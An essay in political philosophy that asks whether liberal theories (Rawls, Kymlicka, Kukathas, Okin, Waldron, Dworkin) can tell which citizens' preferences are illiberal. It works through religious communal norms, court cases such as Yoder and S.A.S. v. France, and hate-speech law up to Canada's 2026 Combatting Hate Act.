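Rawls's definition leaves out some people who pose no threat to anyone's liberty. A Christian who thinks that all other religions are obvious errors does not accept that sincere and intelligent people can disagree about God, and so does not accept the burdens of judgment. The same is true of an atheist who thinks that all religion is an obvious error. Yet both may firmly support religious freedom.

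Kelly and McPherson (2001), in *On tolerating the unreasonable*, would include them. They distinguish between people who are *philosophically* unreasonable, because of what they believe, and people who are *politically* unreasonable, because of how they would treat others in politics. Those who grant their fellow citizens equal status and argue from shared political values are politically reasonable, however narrow-minded their philosophy. Kelly and McPherson think such people are owed a justification like everybody else. Sala reports that one of their examples is a member of a private men's club who has unreasonable views about women but doesn't pursue them in politics.

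The choice between Rawls's definition and Kelly and McPherson's can greatly change how many people are excluded. Suppose that 60 of 100 citizens meet Rawls's full definition. Another 30 support equal rights but think that anyone who disagrees with them about religion is reasoning badly. The remaining 10 would ban other views if they could. Rawls's definition excludes 40 people, while Kelly and McPherson's excludes 10.

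Quong doubts that the 30 count as reasonable. If they deny that disagreement can be reasonable, he asks, what moral reason could they have for seeking justifications that others can accept? A believer could answer that God values only freely chosen faith. That gives believers a moral reason to support religious freedom for everyone, even if they think unbelievers have reasoned badly, but it is not obviously a reason to look for arguments that unbelievers can accept. Quong's objection therefore has some force if reasonable citizens must share an ideal of public argument, but very little if they need only support equal liberty.

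Sala takes a position in between. She agrees with Quong that people who reject the ideal of citizens as free and equal are not politically reasonable, but she denies that all of them are dangerous or need to change. Her example is Jehovah's Witnesses, who she says see other people as souls to save and cooperate peacefully because their mission depends on it. She calls such people "non-reasonable" to distinguish them from fanatics who would impose their beliefs. She would welcome their arguments in public debate, even arguments that others can understand but not accept.

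Kelly and McPherson's distinction is an improvement for a preference filter because it applies to what people want from politics instead of what they believe. The club member's vote for equal pay still counts, despite his opinion of women. But the filter could miss a lot, as another of their examples suggests. They allow that a member of the Ku Klux Klan could make a reasonable argument by appealing to autonomy, if the argument is independent of his racism. He might, for instance, defend parents' freedom to choose a school. Checking that independence would mean asking whether he would still want that freedom if his neighbours were all white, which is the kind of question about motives that a test of content was meant to avoid.

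### Whether the agreement is guaranteed in advance

Rawls wanted principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. But if citizens must accept liberal values to count as reasonable, their agreement is unsurprising. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected that Rawls secures this agreement by leaving out the people who would refuse.

Besch, in *Public Justification, Public Culture, and Domination*, describes a circularity in Rawls's argument. Rawls wants political principles to rest on values that all reasonable citizens can accept, and he identifies reasonable citizens partly by their ability to accept those values. Rawls calls these values "very great values", but Besch replies that calling them that won't convince anyone who disagrees.

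Defenders of other theories, even theocrats, can use the same method. Perfectionists think that the state should promote good ways of life. Paul Billingham argues that they could count as reasonable only those who share certain perfectionist commitments, and could then claim to justify their policies to all reasonable citizens just as well as Quong can.

Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, presents the problem as a dilemma. Theories like Rawls's commonly hold that a state may coerce people only for reasons they have access to. But a man's deepest convictions may tell him to stop his adult daughter from leaving his religion. If the state must give him a reason he can recognise from his own point of view, it may be unable to protect her. If it may stop him without such a reason, the theory loses the requirement that made it distinctive.

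Quong accepts that the state may stop him. Discussing a similar dissenter called Carl, Quong argues that Carl ought to accept freedom and equality as values, and that if he can't see this, the problem is "a defect in Carl" and not in the justification. Van Schoelandt thinks this gives up on justifying anything *to* Carl, since it relies on reasons being correct whether or not he can recognise them. He proposes instead that the state may protect people's rights without such a justification, and that justifying demands to one another is part of what makes people members of a moral community.

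Defenders of Rawls have a better reply to the charge that success is trivial. Rawls presented reasonableness as part of an ideal of citizenship, so his definition describes the citizens of a good democratic society and is not meant to sort the population of an actual one. On this reading, he asks whether people who are all committed to freedom and equality, but disagree about religion and much else, could also agree on principles of justice and keep to them. The answer could be no, because people who all believe in equality might still have religions that lead them to support incompatible constitutions.

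Besch instead takes Rawls to mean actual reasonable citizens, because Rawls repeatedly refers to convictions that "we" hold and because his talk of containing doctrines only makes sense if somebody actually holds them. But if the reply is right that Rawls means ideal citizens, his definition is unsuitable as a filter. A description of ideal citizens can help people judge a constitution without deciding which of today's voters fall short of it, but using it as a filter requires that decision.

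### Rawls's footnote on abortion

Rawls applied the test to abortion in a footnote to the 1993 edition of *Political Liberalism*. He named three political values that bear on the issue: respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women. He wrote that any reasonable balance of the three would give women "a duly qualified right" to end a pregnancy in the first trimester, because women's equality outweighs the other values at that stage.

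*Abortion* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that Rawls called doctrines that deny this right "to that extent unreasonable" and thought that citizens who voted to deny it on the basis of such doctrines violated the requirements of public reason. On this view, many Catholics, among others, would have an unreasonable preference on this issue, though Rawls added that a doctrine can be unreasonable on one issue and reasonable overall.

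The footnote provoked a large literature, much of it from opponents of abortion. In *Justice and the Fetus*, Shaw (2011) agrees with their central objection, though he says he is not arguing against abortion himself. Rawls wanted to settle the question by political values alone, without a philosophical or religious view of the fetus. The objection is that only someone who already thinks a fetus is not a person with a full right to life will weigh its life against other values. Anyone who thinks it is such a person will see the equality of women as no more relevant to abortion than to killing a newborn.

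Rawls's defenders tried to show that the opponents were reasoning badly. Samuel Freeman argued that people who give absolute weight to respect for human life on religious grounds, and almost none to anything else, aren't engaged in public reasoning. Shaw replies that everyone gives respect for life nearly absolute weight when the law forbids murder, and nobody calls that a failure of public reason. Stephen Macedo thought it unreasonable for either side to say that abortion is "not even a close call". Shaw finds this too demanding because it assumes that abortion is open to compromise, which people who regard it as murder deny.

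Shaw also finds support for the opposite conclusion in Rawls's earlier book, *A Theory of Justice*, which gives the full protection of justice to beings with the capacity for moral personality, even if they have not yet developed it. Rawls had infants in mind, but Shaw argues that the same reasoning covers at least some fetuses later in pregnancy, which can be more developed than very premature babies.

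Rawls corrected the footnote in the 1996 paperback edition and again in his 1997 essay *Public Reason Revisited*, where he wrote that people had naturally read it as an argument for a right to abortion and that he had been wrong to leave its purpose in doubt. He admitted that it expressed his opinion, but added that "my opinion is not an argument". He now held that a doctrine denying the right conflicts with public reason only if there is a reasonable argument for the right and no equally reasonable argument against it. He did not claim that this condition holds.

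Cardinal Joseph Bernardin opposed abortion by appealing to public peace, the protection of human rights and commonly accepted standards of moral behaviour. Rawls considered this argument "clearly cast in some form of public reason", though he declined to assess it. Rawls thought Catholics could accept a law permitting abortion as legitimate, not have abortions themselves, and keep arguing for a change, so long as they didn't resist the law by force. Shaw objects that this advice again assumes that abortion isn't murder, since nobody would tell opponents of murder merely to refrain from it themselves.

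In 1993 Rawls thought that a Catholic's vote against first-trimester abortion rested on an unreasonable position. In 1997 he left open whether it did, though nothing about the voters had changed. If the philosopher who wrote the test could mistake his own opinion for its result, an official or a program applying it to thousands of preferences would probably make that error more often. The test is difficult to apply to abortion because it requires deciding whether a fetus is one of the people who should have equal liberty.

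### The four cases

Most supporters of the four contested wishes say they believe in equal liberty, but they disagree with their opponents about what it includes. The test counts the extreme version of each wish as intolerant or illiberal, but doesn't settle whether the ordinary version is.

| Case | A wish that rejects equal liberty | A wish that the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Religious communal norms | "The state should punish anyone who leaves our faith." | "Members who agreed to our marriage rules should keep to them." |
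| Hate-speech restrictions | "The law should punish insults to our religion but allow insults to others." | "The law should punish speech that stirs up hatred against any racial or religious group." |
| Immigration limits | "Citizens with foreign parents should lose the vote." | "The government should admit far fewer immigrants." |
| Majoritarian reforms | "The majority should be able to disenfranchise a minority." | "Parliament should be able to override the constitutional court." |

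Rawls holds that people must always be free to change their faith, which rules out punishing those who leave. But he allows families to follow a traditional division of labour based on religion if it is fully voluntary, and he acknowledges that people dispute what makes it voluntary. A member might choose the best option available to her when all her options are unfair. Whether the marriage rule respects her liberty depends on how good her alternatives must be for her choice to count as voluntary.

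Philosophers who share Rawls's framework reach opposite conclusions about speech. According to Medina, Rawls would restrict political speech, including calls for revolution, only in a constitutional crisis that prevented free institutions from working or protecting themselves. Quong thinks that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march against other citizens' equal standing. Both accept equal liberty, so testing whether someone accepts it doesn't distinguish their positions.

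Immigration mostly falls outside the test. Rawls describes citizenship as a relation within a society that people enter "only by birth and exit only by death". This simplification lets him ask what citizens owe one another, but it leaves out would-be immigrants. A voter who wants to admit far fewer immigrants may still offer fair terms to every fellow citizen and so meet the definition of a reasonable person.

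Rawls treats both supporters and opponents of judicial limits on majority rule as defending part of the same ideal of equal liberty. In his account, political liberty is most extensive when a bare majority can decide everything, and a bill of rights enforced by judges makes it less extensive. Such limits are compatible with equal political liberty if they apply equally to everyone, and they are justified because they protect other liberties. Wanting to remove a limit is therefore not in itself a rejection of equal liberty.

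A preference for giving majorities more power becomes intolerant when the majority wants to use that power to deny somebody a basic liberty. In the debates of 1858, Stephen Douglas wanted the settlers of each American territory to decide for themselves whether to allow slavery, and Abraham Lincoln opposed its spread. Rawls calls Lincoln's position reasonable and Douglas's unreasonable, although Douglas could describe his as a defence of local democracy. Few proposals to limit a court's powers threaten a basic liberty so clearly. The rest raise the question of which constraints on majorities best protect liberty in a particular country, which Rawls places outside the theory of justice.

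## Religious communities that bind their own members

Rawls accepts religious traditions within families as long as people follow them voluntarily, but he doesn't settle what counts as voluntary. Disputes about religious communal norms mostly depend on that question. "Members of our faith should be bound by its marriage rules" could express several wishes. A member may want to follow the rules herself, want the congregation to expel anyone who breaks them, want the courts to enforce them, or want her children to grow up knowing no other way to live. The first wish restricts nobody else. Almost any liberal would call it illiberal to want the courts to enforce the rules against people who have left the faith. Philosophers disagree about wishes between these extremes, such as expelling rule-breakers or raising children to know no other way to live.

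### Restrictions on members and protections from outsiders

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka drew the best-known distinction, between a group's claims against its own members, meant to suppress dissent (*internal restrictions*), and its claims against the larger society, meant to shield the group from outsiders' decisions (*external protections*). Kukathas (1997), in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, quotes Kymlicka's rule that liberals should endorse some external protections, where they make groups more equal, but reject restrictions on members' right "to question and revise traditional authorities and practices".

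This rule follows from Kymlicka's reason for valuing cultures. He thinks people need a culture to choose freely, because it gives them options and makes those options meaningful. Protecting a culture that stops its members from choosing would therefore defeat the purpose.

In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), Kymlicka gives examples of external protections a minority may want, such as reserving some land for its own use or requiring newcomers to live in its region for a long time before they can vote in local elections. He thinks it hypocritical for Western majorities to call such wishes illiberal, since they limit immigration into their own countries for the same reason. However, Marlies Galenkamp notes that he rejects any protection that lets one group oppress or exploit another.

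Some norms protect a community by restricting its members. *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations* (Peetush, 2003) describes Aboriginal peoples who don't regard land as something a person can choose to buy or sell. A ban on selling land prevents rich outsiders from buying up a community's territory plot by plot, but only by also preventing members from selling, including a member who wants to pay for a move to the city. A rule against marrying outsiders works the same way if its purpose is to keep a small religious community from dying out.

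In *Culture Constrains*, Halley objects that Kymlicka gives too much weight to a group's intentions. She argues that cultures constrain people largely through habits and assumptions, so examining conscious intentions won't reveal everything members give up. A survey wouldn't reveal even those intentions, since a member who supports the marriage rule to keep the community alive would give the same answer as one who supports it to keep dissenters in line.

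### Whether freedom to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas starts from freedom of association instead of autonomy. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), he argues that a community's authority over its members is legitimate as long as they acquiesce in it and have the right to leave. In his view, the state should not subsidise communities, officially recognise their leaders, or accept their culture as a defence to a crime, but it also may not intervene to make them more liberal. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains Kukathas's image of society as a sea and associations as islands. On this picture, the society is liberal because people can move between the islands, whatever the rules on each one.

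A self-governing religious minority might forbid its members to preach any other faith. Kymlicka would call this an internal restriction even if nearly all the members supported it and dissenters could leave. Kukathas would tolerate it as long as dissenters could leave.

Cohen goes further in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders*. He argues that the state should let a competent, informed adult sell himself into slavery, because nobody may interfere with conduct unless it harms someone who hasn't consented. Like Kukathas, he would tolerate groups that hinder their members' autonomy but would not protect any group. His principle covers an adult convert who agrees to obey a religious leader. Applying it to the convert's children, who haven't agreed to anything, requires deciding whether a strict upbringing is a harm, and Cohen accepts that no definition of harm is free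 of moral judgment.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin's objections centre on women and children. Kukathas opposes special support for groups partly because their leaders may not share the interests of ordinary members. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) replies that this is equally a reason not to leave groups alone, since the leaders may be men and the powerless members women. She adds that women who have learned from birth that they are inferior may acquiesce because they lack power or self-esteem.

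She also argues that much coercion happens at home, where no official sees it. Kukathas would let a court annul a forced marriage if the bride asked. Okin thinks parents would take this to mean that they may force a daughter to marry if they can get away with it. In one of her examples, an immigrant from rural Iraq asked police in the American Midwest to find his missing daughter. They learned that he had arranged for his daughters, aged 13 and 14, to marry two of his friends in their late twenties. The police arrested him, but Okin thinks nobody would have found out if he hadn't gone to them.

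Leaving can also be very hard. Levy's examples of rules that communities enforce on their own members include shunning among Mennonites and disowning children who marry outside the group. Okin describes Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel where boys learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic, so they are badly prepared for any life except religious study. Members can also lose any share of the community's property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), former members of a Hutterite colony, a Christian community that owns everything in common, sued for a share of its assets after the colony expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada refused. Someone can therefore be legally free to leave but have to do so without money, family or useful schooling. Whether members can really leave depends on how much hardship is acceptable, and Kukathas's principle doesn't set a limit.

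Kymlicka would refuse special rights to a group that openly denied women an education or the vote. But Okin points out that most sex discrimination is informal, and argues that virtually no culture, including the majority's, could pass a test of sex equality in the home. A filter that applied this test strictly would exclude almost everyone's family traditions, while a more lenient one would need a way to decide how much inequality is too much.

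Kukathas agrees that men and elites often dominate communities and that families bully daughters into marriage. He doubts that giving the state more power would help, because elites are also well placed to capture the state, and well-meaning officials can do great damage. He cites the Australian governments that took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and had white foster parents raise them, supposedly for the children's own good.

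His reply about acquiescence applies to preference filters. He argues that if officials disregard a woman's wishes because her upbringing shaped them, they also deny her a voice. If a survey found that most women in a strict community want to keep its marriage rules, discarding their answers would silence the people the filter was meant to help, but counting those answers might mean treating the results of lifelong pressure as free choice. Okin's own proposals avoid this dilemma because they concern what the state should do: stop subsidising such groups, educate their members, and punish coercion where necessary.

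Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that the debate has offered too few options because scholars have overlooked the state's part in making women and girls vulnerable. For example, if a wife's residence permit depends on her staying married, the state has made it harder for her to leave. Changing the permit rules would help her without overriding her wishes or regulating her religion.

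### Non-liberal communities that oppress nobody

Peetush objects that Kymlicka does not distinguish in kind between non-liberal communities and oppressive ones. His example is Tibetan Buddhists, who regard compassion and not harming living things as part of what it means to be a person, not as one option among many. They want their institutions to promote these ideals but don't believe in forcing anyone to live by them. If culture matters only because it helps individuals choose, Peetush argues, liberals have no reason to help such a community preserve its way of life. Deveaux (2000), in *Cultural Pluralism from Liberal Perfectionist Premises*, likewise thinks that valuing culture mainly for the sake of autonomy rules out accommodating non-liberal groups.

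This is a good criticism of Kymlicka's reason for protecting cultures, but it is weaker against his distinction between restrictions and protections. A Buddhist community that teaches compassion and lets its members eat meat hasn't stopped anyone from questioning its traditions, so Kymlicka could call it non-liberal without calling it oppressive. If the community bans the slaughter of animals, whether the ban is oppressive depends on whether people have a basic liberty to kill animals for food. A ban on selling communal land raises the same kind of question. If selling land is not a basic liberty, a people that forbids it resembles a monastery whose monks own nothing, though its members, unlike the monks, were born into the arrangement rather than choosing it.

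Kymlicka also distinguishes judging a community's rules to be illiberal from interfering with the community. According to Galenkamp, Kymlicka would intervene in a national minority, such as an indigenous people, only to stop gross and systematic violations of human rights. Factors relevant to intervention include how severe the violations are, whether members agree with the restrictions, whether dissenters can leave, and what historical agreements exist. He thinks it is more legitimate to impose liberal principles on immigrant groups than on national minorities. A preference filter can't separate judgment from interference, because it removes any preference it classifies as illiberal.

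### Amish parents and high school

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state could require Amish teenagers to attend high school. The Amish are Christians who live apart from modern society, mostly in farming communities. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers, from the Amish and a related church, kept their 14- and 15-year-old children at home after eighth grade, and a court fined each father five dollars.

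The fathers claimed freedom of religion. They believed high school would teach their children to value competition and worldly success and draw them away from the church at a formative age. Wisconsin said it was protecting the children's right to an education, whatever their parents believed. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It stressed that the Amish gave teenagers practical training at home, had supported themselves for generations, and objected to only one or two more years of school. It also saw no reason to think that Amish people who left the community would be unable to find work.

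Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had treated the case as a dispute between the parents and the state. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds. Douglas agreed with the ruling for her father, but he wanted a lower court to hear from the other two children before deciding their fathers' cases.

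By Kymlicka's standard, the parents' wish looks like an internal restriction, since he thinks people should have the social conditions they need to question inherited ways of life, such as a liberal education. The parents could answer that they wanted an external protection from a school system run by outsiders. Kukathas's theory also favours the parents, but because he rejects cultural exemptions from the law, he would have to object to compulsory high school for everyone, not only the Amish. On Okin's argument about exit, the classification would depend on whether a teenager with eight years of schooling could build a life elsewhere. The Court thought so, but a judge who doubted it could accept the Court's concern for religious freedom and still rule for Wisconsin.

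### Membership in the Santa Clara Pueblo

*Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) concerned a Native American people in New Mexico that granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, had married a Navajo man. Their children grew up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, but they couldn't vote there and had no right to stay in their mother's home after her death.

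Martinez claimed equal treatment under a 1968 federal law that applies to tribal governments, while the Pueblo claimed the right to decide who belonged to it. Its council had adopted the rule in 1939, when more members were marrying outsiders and the growing population was putting pressure on its land. The Supreme Court held that the 1968 law did not let Martinez sue the Pueblo in federal court, and left the Pueblo's own institutions to decide whether the rule was fair.

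The rule protected the land by limiting outsiders' claims on it, but it also restricted members by penalising women for their choice of husband. Excluding the children of all mixed marriages would have protected the land at least as well, so the need for protection doesn't explain why the rule treated women differently. The preference for this rule is therefore illiberal by Kymlicka's standard, though he would be reluctant to let an outside court overturn it.

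Kukathas's theory doesn't fit the case well. Martinez's children wanted to belong to the Pueblo, so a right to leave wouldn't have helped them. His theory could allow the Pueblo to exclude them, as any association may choose its members. But he gives a group's authorities no official recognition, so it is harder to see how he could justify the Pueblo's legal immunity from Martinez's suit. Okin's objection applies more directly, since a woman who cared about her children's future would have had a strong reason not to marry the man she wanted.

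### When the majority restricts a religious practice

Majorities also restrict religious practices, often in the name of liberal values. A 2010 French law forbids people to cover their faces in public. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a French Muslim woman who sometimes wore a full-face veil challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights. She said she wore the veil by choice, without pressure from her husband or the rest of her family, and would uncover her face for security checks.

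The applicant argued that the ban violated her freedom of religion and her right to respect for private life. France argued that it protected public safety, equality between men and women, human dignity and the minimum conditions of social life. The Court rejected most of France's arguments. It held that a state can't invoke sexual equality to ban a practice that women such as the applicant defend, and that a general ban went further than public safety required. But it upheld the law by fifteen votes to two, because France could treat showing one's face as part of "living together" and the veil as a barrier to other people's right to live in an open society. The two dissenting judges replied that nobody has a right to communicate with people who don't want to.

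In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee ruled on complaints from two other women punished under the same law, and found that France had violated their freedom of religion. The Committee's findings don't bind France as the European Court's judgments do, but they show that two bodies committed to religious freedom can classify the same ban differently.

In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes how supporters of such bans can misjudge the wearers' motives. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely wore headscarves to school, partly to reassure their conservative parents and partly to show boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw this only as subordination, but Parekh sees the girls as using a tradition both to change it and to preserve it. His example concerns headscarves, which leave the face visible, but a woman may have equally complicated reasons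 for wearing a full-face veil.

Kymlicka's term "internal restriction" can apply to the French ban if France is treated as a community with its own way of life, because the ban restricts how members may dress in order to preserve that way of life. Supporters would say that it protects women from their families and gives everyone a more open society. Quebec's law against religious symbols for some public employees raises a similar dispute. A filter that looked for illiberal preferences only in minority religions would miss support for either law.

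### Parents who withdraw children from lessons

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court applied *Yoder* to children who remain in public schools. A school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary school lessons. It first let parents withdraw their children when teachers used the books, then stopped allowing this. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued, but they didn't ask the schools to remove the books.

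The parents claimed the right to direct their children's religious upbringing. The board said that frequent absences disrupted classes and watching classmates leave could stigmatise children whose families resembled those in the books. The Court voted six to three to order the schools to notify the parents and excuse their children while the case continued. The majority thought the lessons encouraged young children to accept particular moral views about marriage and gender. The dissenters thought the children were only learning that other people exist and live differently, which they considered part of the purpose of public schools.

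Parents who want to withdraw a child from a story are asking for much less than the Amish fathers did, since the child stays in school and learns almost everything else. Their wish is an external protection if the family is the group that needs shielding from the school, but an internal restriction if the child is a member whose own access to ideas matters separately. The order gave the choice to the parents, so a ten-year-old who wanted to stay for the story had no say.

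The majority in *Mahmoud* also widened the reach of *Yoder* by rejecting the reading, common in lower courts, that it was a special case about the Amish. In December 2025 the Court set aside a ruling against Amish parents and schools that had challenged New York's vaccination requirement, and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. Refusing vaccination affects people outside the community, because an unvaccinated child can infect other families' children.

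### What decides the label

Different answers to the three questions can change the classification of the same wish:

| Question | An answer that makes the wish illiberal | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Which liberties are protected? | Amish teenagers are entitled to an education that prepares them for other ways of life. | They are entitled only to leave when they are adults. |
| Whose liberty counts? | A pupil's own wish to hear a story counts separately from the parents' wishes. | Parents exercise the child's religious freedom until the child grows up. |
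| Which reasons are enough to restrict it? | The Pueblo's survival can't justify treating daughters and sons differently. | A small people may use its traditional rules of descent to survive. |

Liberals disagree about which liberties to protect within religious communities. According to a reply to Okin in Boston Review, nearly everyone would let the law stop priests from beating women, but many people object to applying sex discrimination law to religious institutions. These objectors treat safety from violence, but not equal treatment within a church, as a liberty that no religion may override.

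A rule against marrying outsiders can be labelled illiberal in one case and not in another, even when the person labelling it knows exactly what its supporters want. Suppose a congregation expels anyone who marries an outsider, but no court enforces the rule. An adult convert who knew the rule and has friends and a job elsewhere loses little that liberals usually protect. A 19-year-old woman who was born into the congregation and works for her uncle has the same legal right to leave, but she would lose her job and never see her sisters again. Whether the congregation's wish to apply the rule to her is illiberal depends on whether it is acceptable to impose these losses on her for choosing her own husband.

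## Restrictions on hate speech

A criminal law against hate speech binds everyone, including people who think it unjust, whereas a congregation's marriage rule binds only its members. People who want the law to punish speech that stirs up hatred against racial or religious groups want to take away a freedom because they object to how some people use it, so opponents can call this preference intolerant. Supporters can answer that keeping such speech legal forces a minority to live with a public campaign against its right to be there. Whether either charge is fair depends on how the speech affects its targets and how a ban affects the speaker.

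### The assurance of equal standing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity and Defamation*, defends hate-speech laws of the kind found in Canada and much of Europe. He thinks the term "hate speech" is misleading, because "hate" suggests that the law is trying to control feelings and "speech" suggests something blurted out in an argument. Waldron is more concerned with leaflets, posters and web pages, which last and become part of people's surroundings.

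He prefers the older term *group libel*. Ordinary libel law protects one person's reputation, while a law against group libel protects something more basic, the standing of a group's members as people who belong to the society like anyone else.

Waldron starts from the claim that to live normally, people need to be able to count on decent treatment tomorrow, as well as not being attacked or turned away today. He calls this *assurance* and treats it as a public good that a society provides to all its members, largely through what they can see around them. A Muslim family who sees a poster near a school saying that Muslims should get out learns that some of their neighbours don't accept that everyone should have this assurance.

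According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, Waldron thinks it is not enough for the state to punish discrimination and violence and leave the posters alone, because no state can guarantee people's safety without "a complementary assurance that ordinary citizens will play their part". A black customer can sue a restaurant that refuses to serve him, but he can live normally only if most restaurants serve him without a lawsuit.

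Waldron's argument is strongest for lasting, public attacks on people's right to belong at all. One of his examples is neo-Nazis marching through an American suburb with placards reading "Hitler should have finished the job." The argument is weaker if a ban removes the placards but leaves the hostility, because the targets may then feel safer than they are. Waldron hopes these laws reduce discrimination or violence but doesn't try to show that they do, so crime figures alone can't support or refute his argument.

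Waldron also points out that many of these laws don't require a court to decide whether the speaker hates anyone. Under the British Public Order Act of 1986, for example, threatening, abusive or insulting words are a crime if the speaker intends to stir up racial hatred, or if the words are likely to do so in the circumstances. Under the second test, a court has to guess how the words would affect an audience rather than what the speaker's motives were.

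### The legitimacy of the laws that opponents must obey

Dworkin's objection to hate-speech laws rests on the idea that people who lose a vote have a reason to obey the result if they had a fair chance to persuade others first. Suppose parliament forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their race, and an earlier law made it a crime to say in public that the races should live apart. A landlord who believes they should can complain that the state is making him obey a rule he was not allowed to argue against. Dworkin writes in *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, repeating a passage from an earlier work, that a hate-speech law "spoils the democratic justification we have for insisting that everyone obey".

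In *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy* (2017), the law professor James Weinstein calls the speech ban "upstream" and the law about tenants "downstream". He argues that the upstream ban can seriously damage, and in some cases destroy, the legitimacy of the downstream law, but only as applied to people whom the ban kept from objecting.

Waldron replies with an example that MIT OpenCourseWare quotes. After the London bombings of July 2005, some skinheads beat up a Muslim minicab driver. Britain had a law against religious hate speech, so if such laws deprive other laws of legitimacy, we seem to reach the absurd conclusion that it would be wrong for the police to arrest the attackers. Dworkin answers that he never thought hate-speech bans compromised laws against racial violence. He also says that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a law can lose some of it without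 releasing anyone from the duty to obey.

Waldron can also accept that legitimacy comes in degrees. He argues that a ban causes a vanishingly small loss of legitimacy if it has proper safeguards and covers only questions that a society has settled, such as whether people of all races are equal citizens. Under such a ban, the landlord can still say that the tenancy law costs too much or interferes with his property. Dworkin replies that questions about race looked less settled in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States than they had decades earlier. He also denies that anyone can justify a defect in legitimacy "by arguing that it might have been worse".

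Waldron and Dworkin disagree most deeply about what citizens owe one another. Dworkin reads Waldron as weighing the speaker's loss of respect against the target's and finding the target's greater. Dworkin thinks there is nothing to weigh. In his view, a government must treat everyone's life as equally important, but private citizens need not, and the government may not force them to accept an official view of human dignity or stop them from expressing a different one. He uses himself as an example. Many people believe, as Locke did, that nobody can trust an atheist's word. Dworkin finds this deeply offensive and would accept no law based on it, but he concludes, "I must accept the right of others to hold me in contempt."

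This goes too far if it means the law may never protect people's standing among their neighbours. Libel law does that for a shopkeeper whom a rival falsely calls a thief. Dworkin's defenders could reply that a court can check whether the shopkeeper stole anything, but not whether a country would be better off with fewer Muslims. The comparison with libel therefore helps Waldron more with false accusations, such as the claim that all Muslims are terrorists, than with opinions about who should belong.

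Dworkin's stronger objection concerns which words the law would cover. He says that Waldron seems to argue only for banning the crudest speech, which likens people to rats or cockroaches, and that no party hoping for support would talk that way. His own examples of what people say include "They should all be sent back where they came from" and the claim that immigration will destroy the native culture. These are also positions on immigration policy. Banning them would restrict one side of an ongoing political dispute, but a law that exempted them would miss much of the speech that inspires hatred.

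The narrow ban would still have some effect, because people have used burning crosses and Nazi placards, which are as crude as anything Waldron wants to ban. Someone who uses them to frighten a family out of a neighbourhood doesn't need voters' support.

Dworkin's argument also counts against preference filters. A racist can still vote if the law bars him from publishing his views, but a filter that drops his preference excludes him from the count altogether. If silencing him gives him a complaint against the result, ignoring his preference presumably gives him a stronger one. Dworkin's case for excluding external preferences avoids this problem only because he applied it to the reasons officials may give for a policy, not to people's votes.

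### A duty under one law and a violation of another

Using the law to decide which preferences are acceptable might avoid the philosophical dispute. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, seems a natural place to look because it both protects and limits free expression.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". It allows restrictions only if they are provided by law and necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting other people's rights or public order. Article 20 requires states to prohibit by law "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said that a ban under Article 20 must also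 meet the conditions in Article 19, so a government must still show that its particular ban is necessary.

American constitutional law instead presumes that hate speech is protected. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to a rally in 1964. The film showed hooded men around a burning cross, verbal abuse of black people and Jews, and a speech suggesting that the Klan might take revenge on the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if their words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it.

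Speech that stirs up hatred usually can't be punished under *Brandenburg*, because it may call for no crime at all, or for none soon. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court also struck down a city ordinance against burning crosses, swastikas and similar symbols that arouse anger on grounds such as race or religion. It objected mainly that the city had singled out hostile messages on certain subjects. States may still punish true threats, so someone who burns a cross to terrify a particular family can go to prison.

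The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 doesn't require it to restrict speech protected by its Constitution. Suppose a voter in Windsor, Ontario, and another across the river in Detroit both want the law to punish speech that stirs up racial hatred. The treaty requires Canada to have such a law, but American courts would strike down a similar one. A filter based on local law would therefore keep the Canadian's preference and drop the American's.

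It would also have given a different answer in Detroit in 1952, when the Supreme Court, in *Beauharnais v. Illinois*, upheld a man's conviction under a group libel law for distributing racist leaflets in Chicago. Waldron thinks it is now more or less impossible to make a constitutional case for such laws in the United States.

Europeans often told Dworkin that he would support their hate speech laws if he had grown up with their history. He agreed that they might be right, but replied that explaining where a conviction came from doesn't show that it is true. His reply applies equally to Americans who favour *Brandenburg* because they grew up with it.

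### Canada's Combatting Hate Act

Legislators who agree that hate speech should be a crime still have to define hatred. Canada already punished people who wilfully promoted hatred against an identifiable group, such as a racial or religious one, when the Combatting Hate Act received royal assent on 18 June 2026. The act came into force on 18 July. Its text, the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026), defines hatred as an "intense and extreme" emotion clearly linked to vilifying and detesting people. Under the act, a statement doesn't promote hatred "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

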